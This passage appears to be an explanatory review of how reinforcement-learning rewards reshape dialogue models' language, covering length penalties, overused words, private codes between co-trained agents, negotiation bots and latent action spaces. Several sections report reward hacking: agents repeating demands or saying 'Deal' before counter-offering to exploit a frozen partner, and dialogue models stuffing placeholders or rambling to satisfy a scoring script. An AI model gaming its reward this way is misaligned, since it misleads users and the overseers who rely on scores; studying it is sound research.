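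With the KL penalty, the shift was more gradual. By the researchers' formula, their setting should multiply the odds of a version one token shorter by about 1.3 at the smallest length penalty and by about 12 at the largest. A model that began with no preference would then choose the shorter version 56% of the time at the smallest penalty and 92% at the largest.

The model also began to leave out "that" after "so" and "sure", although it had not practised these constructions. Only one of four less similar constructions changed, and only without the KL penalty. In that case, the model shifted towards phrases like "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house".

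The experiment shows that a model trained with a length penalty stops varying its wording to suit the context in the way that people do. It does not show that the penalty makes text hard to read, because both versions of every sentence were good English. Such penalties may also explain the noun stacks and odd verbs of commercial models, but this remains a hypothesis because Clark and colleagues could not observe how those models were trained. A hotel assistant could come under similar pressure without a length penalty, because discounting later rewards favours short conversations, and one way to shorten a conversation is to pack more into each reply.

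### What people prefer

Rewards based on people's judgements often encourage longer replies, as Clark and colleagues point out, so they are a less likely cause of compression. These rewards may explain another complaint, the overuse of certain words.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model had probably not just copied their frequency from its training data. They also weren't especially common in any one national variety of English, which is evidence against a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria.

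A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 suggested that the later stages of training contribute to ChatGPT's style. The base version predicted abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT about as well as human ones. The chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, predicted the ChatGPT abstracts clearly better than the human ones. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have become wary of "delve".

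A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), gave clearer results. In it, the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model each continued nearly 10,000 abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base version. That is an increase of more than 8,000%, but the exact multiple means little because 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two uses in the whole sample. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, which is firmer evidence. Of the 814 words that the tuned version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more common in its output than in the human abstracts.

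To find out whether people like these words, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair came from the same model, covered the same study and had nearly the same length, but one contained many more of the overused words. They left out "delve" and other notorious examples. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they removed careless participants, they had 4,039 judgements, and people had chosen the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

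Even a preference as weak as 52.4% can cause a large change in a model's vocabulary, because training to maximise a reward does not reproduce the raters' proportions. A reward model that fits these choices gives the favoured version a slightly higher score, and RL then reinforces that version whenever the two compete. The penalty of 0.01 per token in Clark and colleagues' experiment was also small, yet its effect was almost total.

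The word with the largest increase, "nuanced", does not fit this explanation. People chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" does, but they noticed the pattern only after the experiment. The abstracts may have differed in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. Meta trained Llama 3 on human preferences with direct preference optimisation, so the study supports a link between preferences and vocabulary but does not show what RL adds.

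It is also unclear why raters would favour such words. Their age and region might matter, or they may skim unfamiliar text and take an impressive word as a sign of quality. In that case, the reward would reflect the conditions of the rating job more than what users want. A tourist who needs a hotel reads the reply to act on it, and a word like "nuanced" would not help.

#### Goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, some users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar. A safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for a check on those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

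Replies in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was almost 80 times as frequent there as in other replies. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To find what else caused it, OpenAI used its coding system Codex to compare answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The comparison quickly showed that the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with those words. OpenAI had wanted to reward playfulness, and goblin metaphors were an easy way to score highly for it.

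Correcting the reward is not enough to remove a habit once it has entered the training examples for later models. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had that personality. Its fine-tuning examples contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction that discouraged mentioning the creatures.

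Another precaution is to use such rewards only briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a final stage of RL that lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rewards learned from preferences only in the last 400, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### Rewards for naturalness

If rewards can create strange language, a reward for normal language might prevent it. Lee and colleagues tested this in their chain of translators by adding two terms to the reward for the first model, which writes the English:

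$$R = \log p(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{English}) + \beta_2 \log p_{\text{G}}(\text{picture} \mid \text{English})$$

The second term, a separate language model's score, rewards fluent English. The third rewards a match with the picture, a form of grounding. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each term counts. With a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, the BLEU scores were:

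| Reward for the first model | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translation only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German and picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German, language model and picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The language model's score restored most of the lost English, but mainly its grammar. Lee and colleagues checked how often the first model produced the words in the correct English translation. Adding the language-model term raised the rate from 57% to 72% for articles and similar words, and from 22% to 55% for the word "to". The rate for nouns hardly changed, from 38% to 39%, and the rate for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. In the caption about an old man in a black jacket, the message became almost perfect English but lost the word "black". A fluency score doesn't penalize a message for leaving out a detail,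 and it rises when the message uses common words.

Adding the picture restored the word "black". Nouns rose to 43% and adjectives to 33%, and Lee and colleagues found no more cases like "punk" for "child". The picture alone did little, because a message can match a picture without being grammatical. A hotel assistant would need a similar combination, because a language model might accept "I've booked you a museum for three nights", while a check against the booking record would catch the mistake.

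The choice of language model also mattered. One trained on picture captions raised the English score to 25.05, and adding the picture raised it to 26.24. For a booking assistant, a language model trained on human clerks' replies would probably be a better standard than one trained on an encyclopaedia.

In this experiment, the German translations were best when the English was most constrained, so keeping the English natural did not hurt performance on the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms narrow the search to a more stable set of messages. The second model had also learned to translate ordinary English into German, so it may have translated messages better when they stayed close to ordinary English.

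DeepSeek's developers did find a cost. An earlier version of their model, R1-Zero, learned from rewards for correct answers and a required format, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For *DeepSeek-R1*, they first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

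This reward is the share of words in the target language, so if English is the target and 36 of 40 words are English, the reward is 0.9. In a comparison of training with and without it, the reward kept the language consistent throughout. Mathematics results were about the same, and programming results were slightly worse. The developers accepted this loss because people preferred the more readable text.

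This reward is easy to calculate but measures only one aspect of naturalness. Forty unrelated English words would earn the full 1.0. The reward also does not prevent all language mixing, which *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in DeepSeek-R1's output.

How much a consistency reward lowers accuracy also depends on which language it requires. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports that models did significantly better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese characters. Forcing the reasoning into the user's own language could therefore make the answers worse. The reply itself, however, usually has to be in the user's language, even if that lowers accuracy. When *Think Natively* (2025) removed the consistency reward from its multilingual model, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English.

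## Training with another machine as the listener

A booking succeeds only if the user understands the assistant, so the reward also depends on who the user is. During training, the user is usually a program, because people are slow and expensive. One older training method needed 100,000 dialogues. At five minutes each, these would take one person about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Lu, Singhal and colleagues add in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) that training with people makes experiments hard to reproduce.

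A program acting as the listener can reply immediately, and many copies of it can run in parallel. But it may not interpret words as people do, and if it is learning alongside the program being trained, the two can settle on meanings that nobody else shares.

### How two programs arrive at a private code

A simulated user might treat the reply "The Alder is a pleasant hotel" as "The Alder has free parking". Suppose the user needs parking and must accept or refuse the hotel on offer. Half of the hotels have parking, and the assistant can see which. So far, the assistant has only learned to call a hotel "pleasant" or "central", and both words are true of every hotel on the list. The assistant and the simulated user each get a reward of 1 if the user accepts a hotel with parking or refuses one without, and 0 otherwise.

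Let $x$ be the probability that the assistant says "pleasant" about a hotel with parking, minus the probability that it says so about a hotel without. Let $y$ be the probability that the user accepts after "pleasant", minus the probability of accepting after "central". If the user accepts half of the offers overall, or the assistant uses the two words equally often, or neither, the chance of success is always

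$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{xy}{2}$$

At the start, neither word has anything to do with parking, so $x$ and $y$ are close to zero and the pair succeeds half the time. The code then develops in four steps:

1. By chance, the assistant says "pleasant" about 55% of the hotels with parking and 45% of the others. The user happens to accept 55% of the time after "pleasant" and 45% after "central". Both gaps are 0.1, and the success rate is 50.5%.
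2. Since the user accepts more often after "pleasant", the assistant earns slightly more by keeping that word for hotels with parking. Training widens $x$.
3. The word is now a better clue, so the user earns more by acting on it. Training widens $y$, which increases the assistant's gain from using the word this way.
4. When both gaps reach 0.6, the pair succeeds 68% of the time. When both reach 1, it always succeeds.

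The reward is now perfect, but "pleasant" has changed its meaning, so a tourist who took the word in its ordinary sense would still choose correctly only half the time. If both gaps had happened to go the other way, "central" would have come to mean "has free parking".

A pretrained assistant might well use the ordinary English phrase for free parking. It is more likely to develop a code if that phrase is still rare in its replies, or if training penalises the phrase's extra words.

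If only the assistant learns, $y$ stays fixed. When $y$ is zero, the choice between the two words doesn't affect the reward, so no code can form. If the simulated user starts with a slight bias, say $y = 0.1$, the assistant can exploit it to reach at most 55%. Freezing the simulated user therefore stops the two from reinforcing each other's biases, but doesn't remove the biases the user already has.

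### Negotiating over books, hats and balls

In an early case from Facebook's research laboratory, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had pairs of people divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) by typing messages. Each player had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points and were chosen so that the two players could not both score 10. At the end, each player separately entered the agreed division. If the two entries differed, or if the players gave up after ten turns, both scored nothing.

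The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations and trained a small network to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then let one copy of the network practise against another, with the points it scored as the reward. When both copies learned, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one copy and trained only the other. They also gave it one imitation update after every four RL updates.

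According to the paper, the Facebook researchers wanted an agent that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training setup to keep its language understandable. They then continued the experiments and released the code publicly. This contradicts the popular story that Facebook shut the agents down out of fear because they had invented a secret language. The researchers mention the divergence only briefly and don't measure it, so this famous case is weak evidence about how far or how fast such language drifts.

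With the frozen partner and the imitation updates, the change was small. Lewis and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on messages written by people, which is higher when the model gives those messages lower probability. It was 5.47 after imitation alone and 5.86 after RL. They note that part of the increase may come from different decisions about what to say. For instance, some agents pretended to want a worthless item so they could give it up later, a tactic people also use.

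The larger problem appeared when the agents negotiated with people, who believed that they were talking to other people. The researchers also tested a form of planning in which the program drafts ten replies, simulates five continuations of each and sends the one with the highest expected score. In this table, a failed negotiation counts as zero points:

| Agent | Points against the frozen partner | Deals with the frozen partner | Points against people | Deals with people |
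|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| RL with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

RL raised the agent's score against the program by 1.7 points but lowered its score against people by 0.4. Lewis and colleagues conclude that pursuing the goal also works better than imitation when the agent negotiates with people. That is true for planning without RL, but for the agents trained by RL it is true only if failed negotiations are excluded.

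The agents trained by RL or equipped with planning tended to reword the same demand every turn. This worked on the frozen partner, but people often preferred to leave with nothing. The agent that combined RL with planning also annoyed people by often opening replies with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this habit came from the recordings, where bargaining rarely continues after such words. After "Deal", a partner trained on those recordings predicted that the negotiation was probably over, whatever came next. The agent exploited that bias much as the assistant exploits a fixed $y$ of 0.1, and the word lost its ordinary meaning even though the partner never changed.

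### When people take the partner's place

Lazaridou and colleagues tested people in the partner's role more systematically. In their game, a speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener tries to pick the scene described. The researchers trained each speaker together with a learning listener, then collected 400 answers from people who read the speaker's messages. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

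| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Caption writer, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Caption writer trained by RL | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Caption writer, RL and some imitation together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen caption writer, direct reranker | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen caption writer, reranker that models the listener | 83% | 86% |

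The speaker that did best with its machine partner was useless to people, unsurprisingly, since it had invented its messages from 100 arbitrary symbols. The results for the caption writers are more worrying for dialogue. The reward changed the way three of them worded their own captions, and people found all three harder to use than the one trained without a reward.

Some of these failures come from broken grammar or false statements, and others from what Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift, in which the partner interprets a message differently than a person would. To isolate pragmatic drift, they restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and true. The example "Mike has a hat", which fitted both pictures, comes from this experiment.

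They then let more of the system learn. When only the choice of caption was trained, the machine listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When the speaker's image-recognition network could also change, the figures were 92% and 90%. When the listener's could change as well, they were 96% and 88%. The sentences were fixed, so the programs must have changed how they linked sentences to pictures. Chance may explain some of the small drop among people, but the machine listener's simultaneous gain is what one would expect from a private code.

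The last two rows of the table show a remedy called reranking, which freezes the caption writer, draws 20 captions from it, and trains a separate component to choose which one to send. The reward affects only this choice, so it cannot alter the caption writer's English. One version learns directly how well each caption suits the task. The other estimates how likely a listener would be to pick the right picture after reading the caption, and combines this with the caption's probability under the frozen model. This second version reached 86% with people, clearly above the 78% of the caption writer without a reward.

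A reranker can still choose badly. The direct version sometimes seemed to use "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". A reranker also needs at least one good caption among the 20. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to do poorly with a general model such as GPT-2, whose samples may not fit the situation at all. Reranking would do little for a hotel assistant that almost never asks about parking, because the question would rarely be among the candidates.

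### Teaching the language to a student

Lu and colleagues do let the speaker's wording change, but they repeatedly pass it through a learner that is likely to lose the odd parts. They took the idea from research on how languages evolve. Each generation learns from a limited number of examples, so regular patterns survive more easily than arbitrary ones. Their method, seeded iterated learning, repeats this cycle:

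1. Copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its partner on the task for a limited time, during which its language may begin to drift.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many new situations.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, with a limited number of updates.
5. Let the student's partner adjust to the student's language, then start again.

The method is called "seeded" because each student starts from an earlier version of itself, which was first trained on human text, rather than from random parameters. The method needs no human examples after that first stage.

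Lu and colleagues tried it on Lee and colleagues' chain of translators, from French through English to German. Each stage of their comparison started from the same pretrained pair. The BLEU scores were approximately:

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Only the second model learns | 29.4 | 21.0 |
| Both models learn freely | 19.2 | 27.0 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

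Freezing the model that writes English preserved its language but gave up more than half of the possible gain in German. Training it freely produced the full gain but ruined its English. Seeded iterated learning produced the gain in German while preserving the English.

The researchers also compared seeded iterated learning with training on both the task and imitation of human translations in every update, which is similar to what Lewis and colleagues did. With a small weight on imitation, the German was almost as good as with seeded iterated learning, but the English drifted. With a large weight, the English was up to 1.2 points better, but the German was 3.6 points worse. Fixed human examples pull the model back towards a language that may not suit the task, whereas the teacher's messages come from the task itself.

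Two further tests support the explanation that imitation filters out drift. In most rounds, an outside language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and continued with ordinary joint training, the English deteriorated sharply while the task score kept rising. The cycle's benefit is not permanent, so it has to continue for as long as the model is trained on the reward.

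The filter should work best against erratic habits, but a student would easily learn a consistent code, such as using "pleasant" for every hotel with parking. The main protection against such a code is to train the teacher on the task only briefly. In a simpler game with a made-up language, Lu and colleagues found that long periods of task training gave poor results because the teacher had drifted before the student began to learn.

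These results are encouraging, but they are still some way from a hotel assistant. Each exchange was a single message, and the English writer received the reward as a signal passed back through its partner, not through the policy gradient. The model still wrote wrong captions when it encountered rare words. No one tested whether people found the English easier to use, although the scores against human translations make it likely.

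### Writing for other models

Today's assistants have far more practice communicating with other programs than Lewis's negotiators had. They write instructions, work summaries and code explanations for other models. Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, gave this practice as the main cause of the dense style that developers call "Claudish". According to IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kernion's explanation, later models were trained extensively to write technical explanations for other AI models, and their style adapted to those readers.

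Kernion argues that a language model can keep much more text in its working memory than a person can and picks up subtler cues, so a dense explanation that suits a model overwhelms a human reader. Kernion traces the problem to the rewards, some of which favour text that models understand and others text that people understand. The more training a model gets on mathematics and code, the more its developers have to reward short, readable explanations to compensate.

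Dense text such as "Merge is owner-gated" differs from the private code in the hotel example because its words keep something close to their usual senses. It can also develop when only the writer is learning. If the listener is a frozen model that can read compressed text, the writer loses nothing by leaving out words that a person would need. Lu and colleagues mention an early parallel from a guessing game between programs, where "is it a cat?" shrank to "is cat?".

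Kernion works on the training and so is well placed to know, but gave no experiment to support the explanation. Clark and colleagues instead suspect pressure for brevity in training that rewards correct answers. Both causes could easily work together, since a length penalty rewards compression, and compressed text that is hard for people to read need not be hard for a machine to process. To separate them, a developer would have to train the same model twice with the same length penalty, once for human readers and once for machines.

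Kernion also said that Anthropic had struck a better balance with Claude Opus 5.5, but did not claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6, the last model before the decline. Outside measurements show that it improved on its immediate predecessor, Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, describes how the marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. A measure of how far a model's word frequencies differ from people's fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as the human writers did.

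The improvement may have continued with Anthropic's larger models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its own testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models. These improvements don't show what caused the dense style, because a reward for readability would help whether the density came from machine readers or from a length penalty.

### Simulators trained on human conversation

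An obvious remedy is to train the simulated user on real conversations and then freeze it. It should then understand what people understand, and because it no longer changes, it cannot join the system being trained in inventing a code. Some developers already freeze their simulators, as in *MIMESIS*.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that freezing the listener helped most of the speakers they tested. They retrained four speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, and three of them did better with people than the versions that had learned alongside their listeners. The caption writer with a KL penalty, for instance, rose from 69% to 75%. The exception, which combined RL with imitation, fell from 71% to 68%.

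But a frozen simulator is a less reliable test of an assistant that has trained against it. Lazaridou and colleagues had also used the fixed listener to test the original four speakers, which had learned with other partners. The listener's success rate with them averaged only 1.5 percentage points above people's. For the speakers that had trained against it, the average gap was 6.5 points, and all four did better with the listener than with people. Four speakers are a small sample, and one of them had a slightly larger gap before, but the average gap changed in the direction one would expect if the speakers had learned what worked on this particular listener.

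Lewis's frozen partner had also learned from thousands of human conversations, but the deal rate with it rose as the deal rate with humans fell. It had learned how people usually answer typical messages. Few people in the recordings had made the same demand five times, so the partner had little data on how someone reacts to that. RL tends to produce such unfamiliar situations because it searches for behaviour that gets more reward than the behaviour in the recordings.

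A better simulator would narrow this gap, and a current language model imitates people far more convincingly than a small network from 2017. But it also reads far better than people do. A simulated tourist built on such a model could easily book a room from "Friday-start north-side budget-room availability confirmed", so the reward would not favor normal sentences. To imitate a human listener, the simulator would have to get confused, lose patience and ask again where people do. Training it to produce human-sounding messages does not ensure this.

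Lu and colleagues also mention training with a whole population of partners, so that no pair can drift into a language of its own. In the hotel example, one simulated user might lean towards accepting after "pleasant" and another after "central", so the assistant would gain little from favouring either word. The benefit depends on how different the partners are. Simulators built from the same language model and the same recordings would probably share many biases and the ability to follow text that would confuse a tourist. Regular tests with people would show where the simulators differ from real users, and these tests need far fewer conversations than training does.

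## Letting the model choose from fewer actions

Reranking limited Lazaridou and colleagues' system to choosing among finished captions, and other methods also reduce the policy's options. A hotel assistant might choose among abstract moves, learned codes, stock phrases, finished sentences or a short list of likely words. With fewer options, good replies should be easier to find, and optimizing for the reward should distort the wording less.

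### Hand-written dialogue acts

The most abstract of these choices is a dialogue act, which consists of an intent and, where needed, a slot and a value. In inform(area=centre), the intent is "inform", the slot is "area" and the value is "centre". The policy picks the act, and a separate generator turns it into a sentence such as "It's in the centre." RL changes only how likely the policy is to pick each act, so it cannot alter how the generator words it.

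If a developer writes 50 acts and lets each reply combine one to three of them, there are 20,875 combinations, compared with $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. The developer can also read the list, remove an act that causes trouble and see from the logs which acts the assistant chose.

However, defining the acts and labeling the recorded conversations with them takes a lot of work, and the results still depend on the generator, as Lubis and colleagues point out. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, add that lists of acts suit only domains simple enough for a designer to cover completely. If nobody wrote an act for pets, the assistant can't tell a user whether the hotel takes dogs, however long it trains.

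The choice of act can matter much more than the wording. Lubis and colleagues tested HDSA, a model that predicts dialogue acts and then puts them into words. It scored 82.5 on Success when given the acts that the human clerks had used, and 74.5 when it used its own predictions. BLEU (on a scale from 0 to 1) was nearly the same, at 0.21 and 0.20. HDSA learned by imitation alone, so RL could try to close the eight-point gap by improving the choice of acts, without changing how the model puts them into words.

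### Latent actions

Zhao and colleagues wanted the benefits of dialogue acts without the labelling. In their method, Latent Action Reinforcement Learning (LaRL), the system works out its own set of moves from human conversations. Each move is a latent action, a code that determines the content of the reply:

1. An encoder reads the conversation and assigns probabilities to the values of ten variables, each of which has 20 possible values.
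2. The system draws one value for each variable, and the ten values together form the code.
3. A generator writes a reply from the code.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the generator together so that the human's reply becomes more probable.
5. The researchers then freeze the generator, and the policy gradient changes only the encoder.

Nobody assigns meanings to the codes. One code might come to produce questions about the area and another might produce offers of a room, because that helps the generator reproduce what people wrote.

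There are $20^{10}$ codes, or about ten trillion, but the encoder chooses the ten values separately, so it computes only 200 probabilities for a whole reply, whereas GPT-2 computes 50,257 for every token. The policy also makes fewer decisions. If a booking takes six replies of 20 tokens, word-level RL has to divide the credit among 120 token choices, while LaRL divides it among six codes.

In the imitation stage, with $z$ for the code, $h$ for the conversation so far and $y$ for the human reply, training maximises

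$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid h)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z \mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards codes from which the generator can reproduce the human reply. In the second, $p(z)$ gives every value the same probability, so the term discourages the encoder from concentrating probability on a few values. This helps during reinforcement learning, because a policy that always picks the same code provides no data on whether other codes would earn more reward. When Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, their best negotiation score was 4.23, compared with 7.27 when $\beta = 0.01$.

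With the more common objective, a second network uses the human reply to choose the code during training. No human reply is available when the system is in use, so the generator then receives codes unlike those it was trained on. Removing this mismatch lowered perplexity on the negotiation data from 80.41 to 5.35.

In the RL stage, the update is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R_t \sum_{m=1}^{10} \nabla \log p(z_{t,m} \mid h_t)\right]$$

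where $R_t$ is the discounted reward from turn $t$ onwards, less a baseline, and $z_{t,m}$ is the value of variable $m$ at that turn. No word appears in the formula.

#### Negotiation

Zhao and colleagues first compared LaRL with word-level RL on Lewis and colleagues' game of books, hats and balls, against a simulated partner. The word-level model had the same mix of RL and imitation updates as Lewis and colleagues' agent, while LaRL had only RL updates at this stage. Perplexity is again for messages that people wrote, and the last column counts the different replies that the model used across all the test negotiations:

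| Model | Perplexity | Points | Deals | Different replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before RL | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word-level, after RL | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| LaRL, before RL | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| LaRL, after RL | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level model scored slightly more points, but used only five sentences. It learned to repeat its demand for the hat and the balls until the simulated partner gave in. Against the same partner, LaRL came to use more sentences than before, including questions about what the partner wanted and a variety of offers. This is good evidence that the choice of action space affects which strategy RL finds. Nobody tested LaRL with people, so the result doesn't show that it negotiates better with them.

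To compare models fairly, Zhao and colleagues measure the reward each one reaches before its perplexity passes a given limit. At a limit of 7, LaRL's final model qualifies with 7.27 points, but they have to use an earlier, less successful version of the word-level model.

#### MultiWOZ

For MultiWOZ, the researchers drew a recorded conversation, had the model write a reply at every turn of the clerk's, and used the Success score as the reward. The best word-level model this time had no imitation updates:

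| Model | Perplexity | BLEU | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before RL | 3.98 | 18.9 | 71.33 | 60.96 |
| Word-level, after RL | 17.11 | 1.4 | 80.5 | 79.07 |
| LaRL, before RL | 4.05 | 19.1 | 67.98 | 57.36 |
| LaRL, after RL | 5.22 | 12.8 | 82.78 | 79.2 |

Both models reached almost the same Success score. The word-level model did so by filling its replies with placeholders for train numbers, days and places, since the scoring script only checks whether the required details appear. In one reply it gave the day twice in a row and the train number four times. LaRL gave the train's departure and arrival in a complete sentence and offered to book it. Adding one imitation update per hundred RL updates improved the word-level model's language but limited its reward.

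LaRL's language got worse, with its BLEU falling by a third. The size of its advantage over word-level RL is also in doubt. In *Modelling Hierarchical Structure between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) retrained both systems with the original code and scored them with an updated version of the official script. Word-level RL reached 86.59 on Success with a BLEU of 14.08, and LaRL 84.98 with 12.01. On a corrected version of the corpus, LaRL was ahead on Success by less than two points and still slightly behind on BLEU.

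A new scoring script alone seems unlikely to raise BLEU from 1.4 to 14, so the two word-level models probably differed. Word-level RL may be very sensitive to when training stops. The new word-level model still had the old fault, though. In one sample conversation, it repeatedly gave the same train's number and price within a single reply. A BLEU of 14 does not rule out such repetition, so the re-run weakens LaRL's lead in the scores more than it weakens the original diagnosis.

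### Phrases and options

A single code has to specify everything in a reply, such as an apology, a hotel's name and a question about dates. Yamazaki and Aizawa (2021), in *Phrase-Level Action Reinforcement Learning for Neural Dialog Response Generation*, argue that this mixes content with sentence structure, and let the policy build each reply from phrases instead. Their model has 400 hidden states, each producing a phrase of up to four tokens. One state learned the beginnings of questions, such as "what day" and "what time", and another learned endings, such as "to stay?" and "to book?". The model learns the phrases from human clerks, and RL then changes only which state follows which.

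A reply of 20 tokens takes at least five phrases, and there are $400^5$ possible sequences of five states, which happens to equal the number of codes in LaRL. Unlike LaRL's policy, this one can change one part of a reply and keep the rest.

Before RL, the phrase model scored only 46.3 on Success and 15.7 on BLEU. RL with a reward combining Inform, Success and BLEU raised these to 79.3 and 18.0. When BLEU was left out of the reward, it still rose to 17.1, with Success at 78.9. So reward training doesn't always make replies less like a clerk's, at least when the model starts out weak and can only rearrange phrases that clerks used.

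But the phrases limit what the model can express. In 16.4% of the test cases, the available phrases lacked at least one detail from the human reply, such as a name or a price range. Yamazaki and Aizawa consider this acceptable because another reply may be just as good. That is often true of a recommendation, but a user who asks for a hotel's phone number needs that number. Fixed phrases can also fit together awkwardly, and systems without RL still had higher BLEU scores, up to 23.6.

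Wang and colleagues let RL change the words again. Their system, HDNO, uses the option framework, in which a high-level policy picks an option, here a latent dialogue act, and a low-level policy then chooses words one at a time until the option ends. Both policies learn from the same reward, which combines success with a small bonus for words to which a language model assigns high probability.

They found that the two levels should not learn at the same moment. An act is worth choosing only if the generator words it well, so if the generator changes in the same update, the policy has learned the value of an act that no longer exists in that form. HDNO therefore updates one level while the other stays fixed, and then swaps them. All the scores below come from the updated script:

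| System | Inform | Success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level RL | 90.29 | 86.59 | 14.08 |
| LaRL | 93.49 | 84.98 | 12.01 |
| HDNO, before RL | 69.50 | 62.00 | 19.10 |
| HDNO, both levels at once | 83.20 | 73.50 | 19.82 |
| HDNO, levels in turn | 96.40 | 84.70 | 18.85 |

HDNO kept nearly all of its BLEU even though the reward could change its wording. The bonus for likely words explains little of this, because BLEU was still 18.51 with success as the only reward. One possible reason is that HDNO's generator uses both the conversation and the code, whereas LaRL's uses only the code. An odd code would then do less damage, because the generator could still base a sensible reply on the conversation. Thirty people who rated sample replies also preferred HDNO to both rivals, and its lead over LaRL was especially large in ratings of how well the replies suited the conversation.

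### Bad language from a frozen generator

LaRL's BLEU fell even though its generator was frozen, because RL can shift the policy towards codes that were rare or absent during imitation. The generator writes well only from the kinds of code that were common then.

*Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies*, by Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas, uses codes made of continuous numbers instead of a choice among 20 values, so the policy can move arbitrarily far from familiar codes. Without further restraint, it reached top scores on Success with a BLEU of practically zero. When a user asked for a booking reference, the system answered with a long string of hotel names and reference numbers. Like the word-level model, the policy had learned to exploit the scoring script, though it chose codes rather than words. It selected unusual codes that made the generator ramble, and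 a rambling reply is more likely to include the details the script checks for.

Training included a penalty for unusual codes and mixed earlier successful replies into each update. The final system scored 95.9 on Success and 10.3 on BLEU, while a version with a fixed set of values scored 92.1 and 14.3. Across many training runs with different amounts of restraint, the best available BLEU fell as Success rose, so a developer had to trade one for the other.

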